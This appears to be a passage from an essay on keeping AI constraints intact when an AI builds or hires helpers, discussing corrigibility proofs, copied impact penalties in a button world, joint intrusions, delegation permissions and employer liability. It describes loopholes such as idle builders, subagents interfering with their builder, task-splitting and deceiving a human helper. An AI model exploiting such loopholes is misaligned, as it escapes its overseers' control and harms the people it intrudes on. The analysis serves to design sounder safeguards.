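*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by the computer scientist Aran Nayebi, describes an agent with five scores, in strict order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The low-impact score is a version of attainable utility preservation. The agent can also "spawn" a new agent with a given program, and Nayebi's definition of corrigibility requires every spawned agent to be corrigible as well.

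Nayebi proves a limit on the probability that the agent will act without approval, lie or do something irreversible over a fixed number of rounds, even if its learned scores and planning are slightly wrong. The limit doesn't cover failures by spawned agents. Instead, Nayebi defines the spawn action so that each new agent inherits the five scores. The theorem therefore assumes inheritance, and doesn't show that an agent free to write any program would choose to pass its values on. This assumption is important because the low-impact score uses the stepwise inaction baseline, under which an agent that builds a subagent and then stays idle isn't penalized for what the subagent does. As a second safeguard, the ideal agent waits for approval before acting, so a human would have to approve each new agent.

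The limit also requires large gaps between the priorities. According to the proofs in the extended version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adjusting the weights is enough to create these gaps only if the discount factor is below 1/3, or lower still in some cases. At 1/3, a reward three steps ahead is worth less than 4% of an immediate one, so the agent would discount the future too steeply for most long projects. For agents with higher discount factors, Nayebi proposes capping the rewards.

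A builder could also try to check each subagent before starting it. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break the rules, because an agent might break them only if some calculation finishes, and no general method can predict whether a calculation will finish. Checking a limited number of steps is easier. But the check in Nayebi's proof runs the agent repeatedly and accepts it if the estimated chance of a violation is below a quarter, so an agent that breaks the rules in one run out of ten could pass. The builder doesn't have to judge every possible agent, though, and could build only subagents simple enough to verify.

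### Two robots and one penalty

Even if the AI copies its constraint into everything it builds, this can fail because the copied penalty still refers to the builder, as Armstrong noted in the comments on *Appendix*.

Take two robots in Armstrong's button world, where robot A builds robot B. A stays eight steps from the red button, where its attainable utility, $V_A$, equals its baseline of 0.66. A's penalty is the weight $\lambda$ times

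$$D_A = |V_A - 0.66|.$$

If A copies this formula into B, then B can stand beside the red button, with an attainable utility of 0.95, and incur no penalty, because $V_A$ is still 0.66. The copied penalty doesn't limit B's own power, but it does give B a reason to keep $V_A$ at 0.66, even by interfering with A. If a person carries A to within four steps of the button, $V_A$ rises to 0.81, and B is penalized $0.15\lambda$ on every turn until it drags A back or blocks A's path.

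A boundary constraint can fail in the same way. If robot B is given the rule "Robot A must not enter Bob's house", B can obey it perfectly and still enter. Nayebi writes of spawned agents inheriting their values "verbatim", but if a score that rewards A for waiting for approval were copied word for word into B, it would reward B when A waits. Nayebi's definition is clearly meant to make each new agent itself wait for approval, so the reference to A has to become a reference to B when the rule is copied.

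The simplest change is to make the rule refer to whichever robot is running it. If B is penalized for raising its own attainable utility above 0.66, it receives a penalty of $0.29\lambda$ for each turn beside the red button. B's penalty for taking the short corridor is then the same as A's would have been, so A no longer gains by sending B that way.

But B also needs a baseline, and it has no past to take one from. If A had never acted, B wouldn't exist and its attainable utility would be 0, so with that baseline B would be penalized $0.66\lambda$ per turn just for standing where A stands. If the baseline is instead B's own first state, A has a reason to make B as powerful as possible before switching it on. Giving B its builder's baseline works here because the two robots have the same abilities, but it is less clear what baseline to give a drone built by a desktop computer.

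Separate penalties can also miss what the robots could do together. Suppose the red button works only while somebody holds down a lever on the other side of the room, and a press is then worth 1. A and B each have a fixed program that ignores the other and leaves both the lever and the button alone. Let $v(\pi, \rho)$ be the reward when A follows policy $\pi$ and B follows policy $\rho$, and let $\hat\pi$ and $\hat\rho$ be their actual policies. Then

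$$\max_{\pi} v(\pi, \hat\rho) = 0, \qquad \max_{\rho} v(\hat\pi, \rho) = 0, \qquad \max_{\pi,\rho} v(\pi, \rho) = 1.$$

Neither robot can collect the reward by changing only its own behaviour, so neither is penalised for an ability that the two have together. A penalty on the third quantity would cover that ability.

To calculate that quantity, designers need to know which machines belong to the group. The AI could keep a register of everything it builds or instructs, but it would have a reason to use things that don't have to be on the register. Including everybody who might help in the group would be worse, because the AI would again have a reason to hold people back.

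### When every robot complies

A constraint on each robot can also allow too much in total. Suppose each robot may ring Bob's doorbell once a day. An AI with a thousand robots could ring it a thousand times a day without any robot breaking the rule.

Some joint intrusions don't show up when we examine the robots one at a time. Imagine that Bob's parcel is in an electronic locker that opens if two radio signals match, and that each of two robots sends a 0 or a 1 at random. One signal doesn't help us predict whether the locker will open, because the other is equally likely to match it or not, but with both signals we know for certain. If we measured each robot's intrusion by how much information its own signal gives about the locker, the result would be 0 bits for each robot but 1 bit for the pair. Critch's infiltration avoids this error because it is measured over the whole environment at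 once, but a robot that monitored only its own contribution would not detect the intrusion.

Ordinary delegation has the same problem. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal, that someone can split a harmful goal into tasks that each look innocent. The harm may appear only when the results are combined, so an agent that screens its own task can't be expected to find it. Whoever assigns the tasks can see it more easily, so the constraint has to cover the plan as well as the helpers.

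### Carts and neighbours

If the AI may use only intermediaries that obey its constraint, it isn't allowed to push a cart or set a thermostat, because neither device can follow a rule. If designers exempt everything that can't follow rules, the AI has a reason to build a robot too simple to follow them, such as one that drives a fixed route through Bob's door.

A better approach is to treat whatever an object does after the AI sets it going as the AI's own act, and to require only machines that can follow rules to obey the same constraint themselves. Designers still have to decide which machines can follow rules, but a mistake is less serious than it would be under a ban on subagents, because the constraint covers both kinds of machine.

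The AI can't program people to follow a rule, but it could ask Alice to promise not to enter Bob's house without his agreement, and hire her only if she promises. This prevents the case of the hired neighbour, because the job itself would break the promise. It doesn't prevent the case of the deceived neighbour, because Alice could promise sincerely and then go in after the AI falsely tells her that Bob agreed. The rule therefore has to require the AI to be honest with its helpers, as well as requiring them to obey the constraint.

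An inheritance rule looks most promising in the case of the informed neighbour. The AI neither built nor hired Alice, so under this rule, unlike the but-for rule, it can answer her question without being penalised. But an AI that wanted the parcel could exploit this by dropping hints to neighbours until one of them went in. Designers would have to decide when prompting somebody counts as engaging them, which may well depend on what the AI intended.

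### Rules for delegation in practice

For software agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose controlling permissions instead of values. An agent that delegates part of its task could pass on only the permissions needed for that part, and never its full set. Separate rules would limit which permissions each agent may grant. If an agent behaves suspiciously, the system would revoke permissions along the whole delegation chain.

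This avoids the copied-penalty problem. If the AI has no permission to open a file, it can't give that permission to its subagent, whatever the subagent's goal. But this works only where something checks permissions, as a computer does before opening a file. Bob's front door opens for anybody with a key, and Alice already has one, so the AI doesn't need to give her any permission. Deceiving her is a human version of what computer scientists call the *confused deputy* problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing access that it legitimately has.

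Tomašev and colleagues also propose that each agent be responsible for the work it delegates. If agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C, then B answers to A for C's mistakes. B may then seek compensation from C. In long chains, they suggest fixed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask a human for new authority. They warn against putting a person in the chain merely to take the blame for outcomes that person can't control. They don't report an experiment testing whether agents under this design would look for ways around it.

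English and American law apply a comparable rule to employers, who are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Unlike in innocent agency, the employee may know that the act is wrong. This liability gives employers a reason to choose, train and supervise staff carefully before anything goes wrong, which is close to what an inheritance rule requires of an AI.

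But the employer usually isn't liable for an independent contractor, and courts have traditionally separated contractors from employees partly by how much control the employer has over the work. An AI under the same rule would have a reason to give up control of its helpers. The law partly closes this gap by not letting employers hand some duties to a contractor, such as certain duties about especially dangerous work. Designers could treat the duty not to intrude on Bob the same way, so the AI would remain responsible for it however independent its helper was.

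Liability also requires somebody who can pay. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a GPT-4-era OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, argues that at least one person, company or other legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an AI agent causes. The AI cannot be the only accountable party. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer, the company running the assistant, the user and even the airline could each have prevented this, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want society to agree beforehand on each party's duties, so that it is possible to identify who failed to meet them. For an AI that builds other agents, these duties could include checking that its constraint is passed on to every agent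 it starts.
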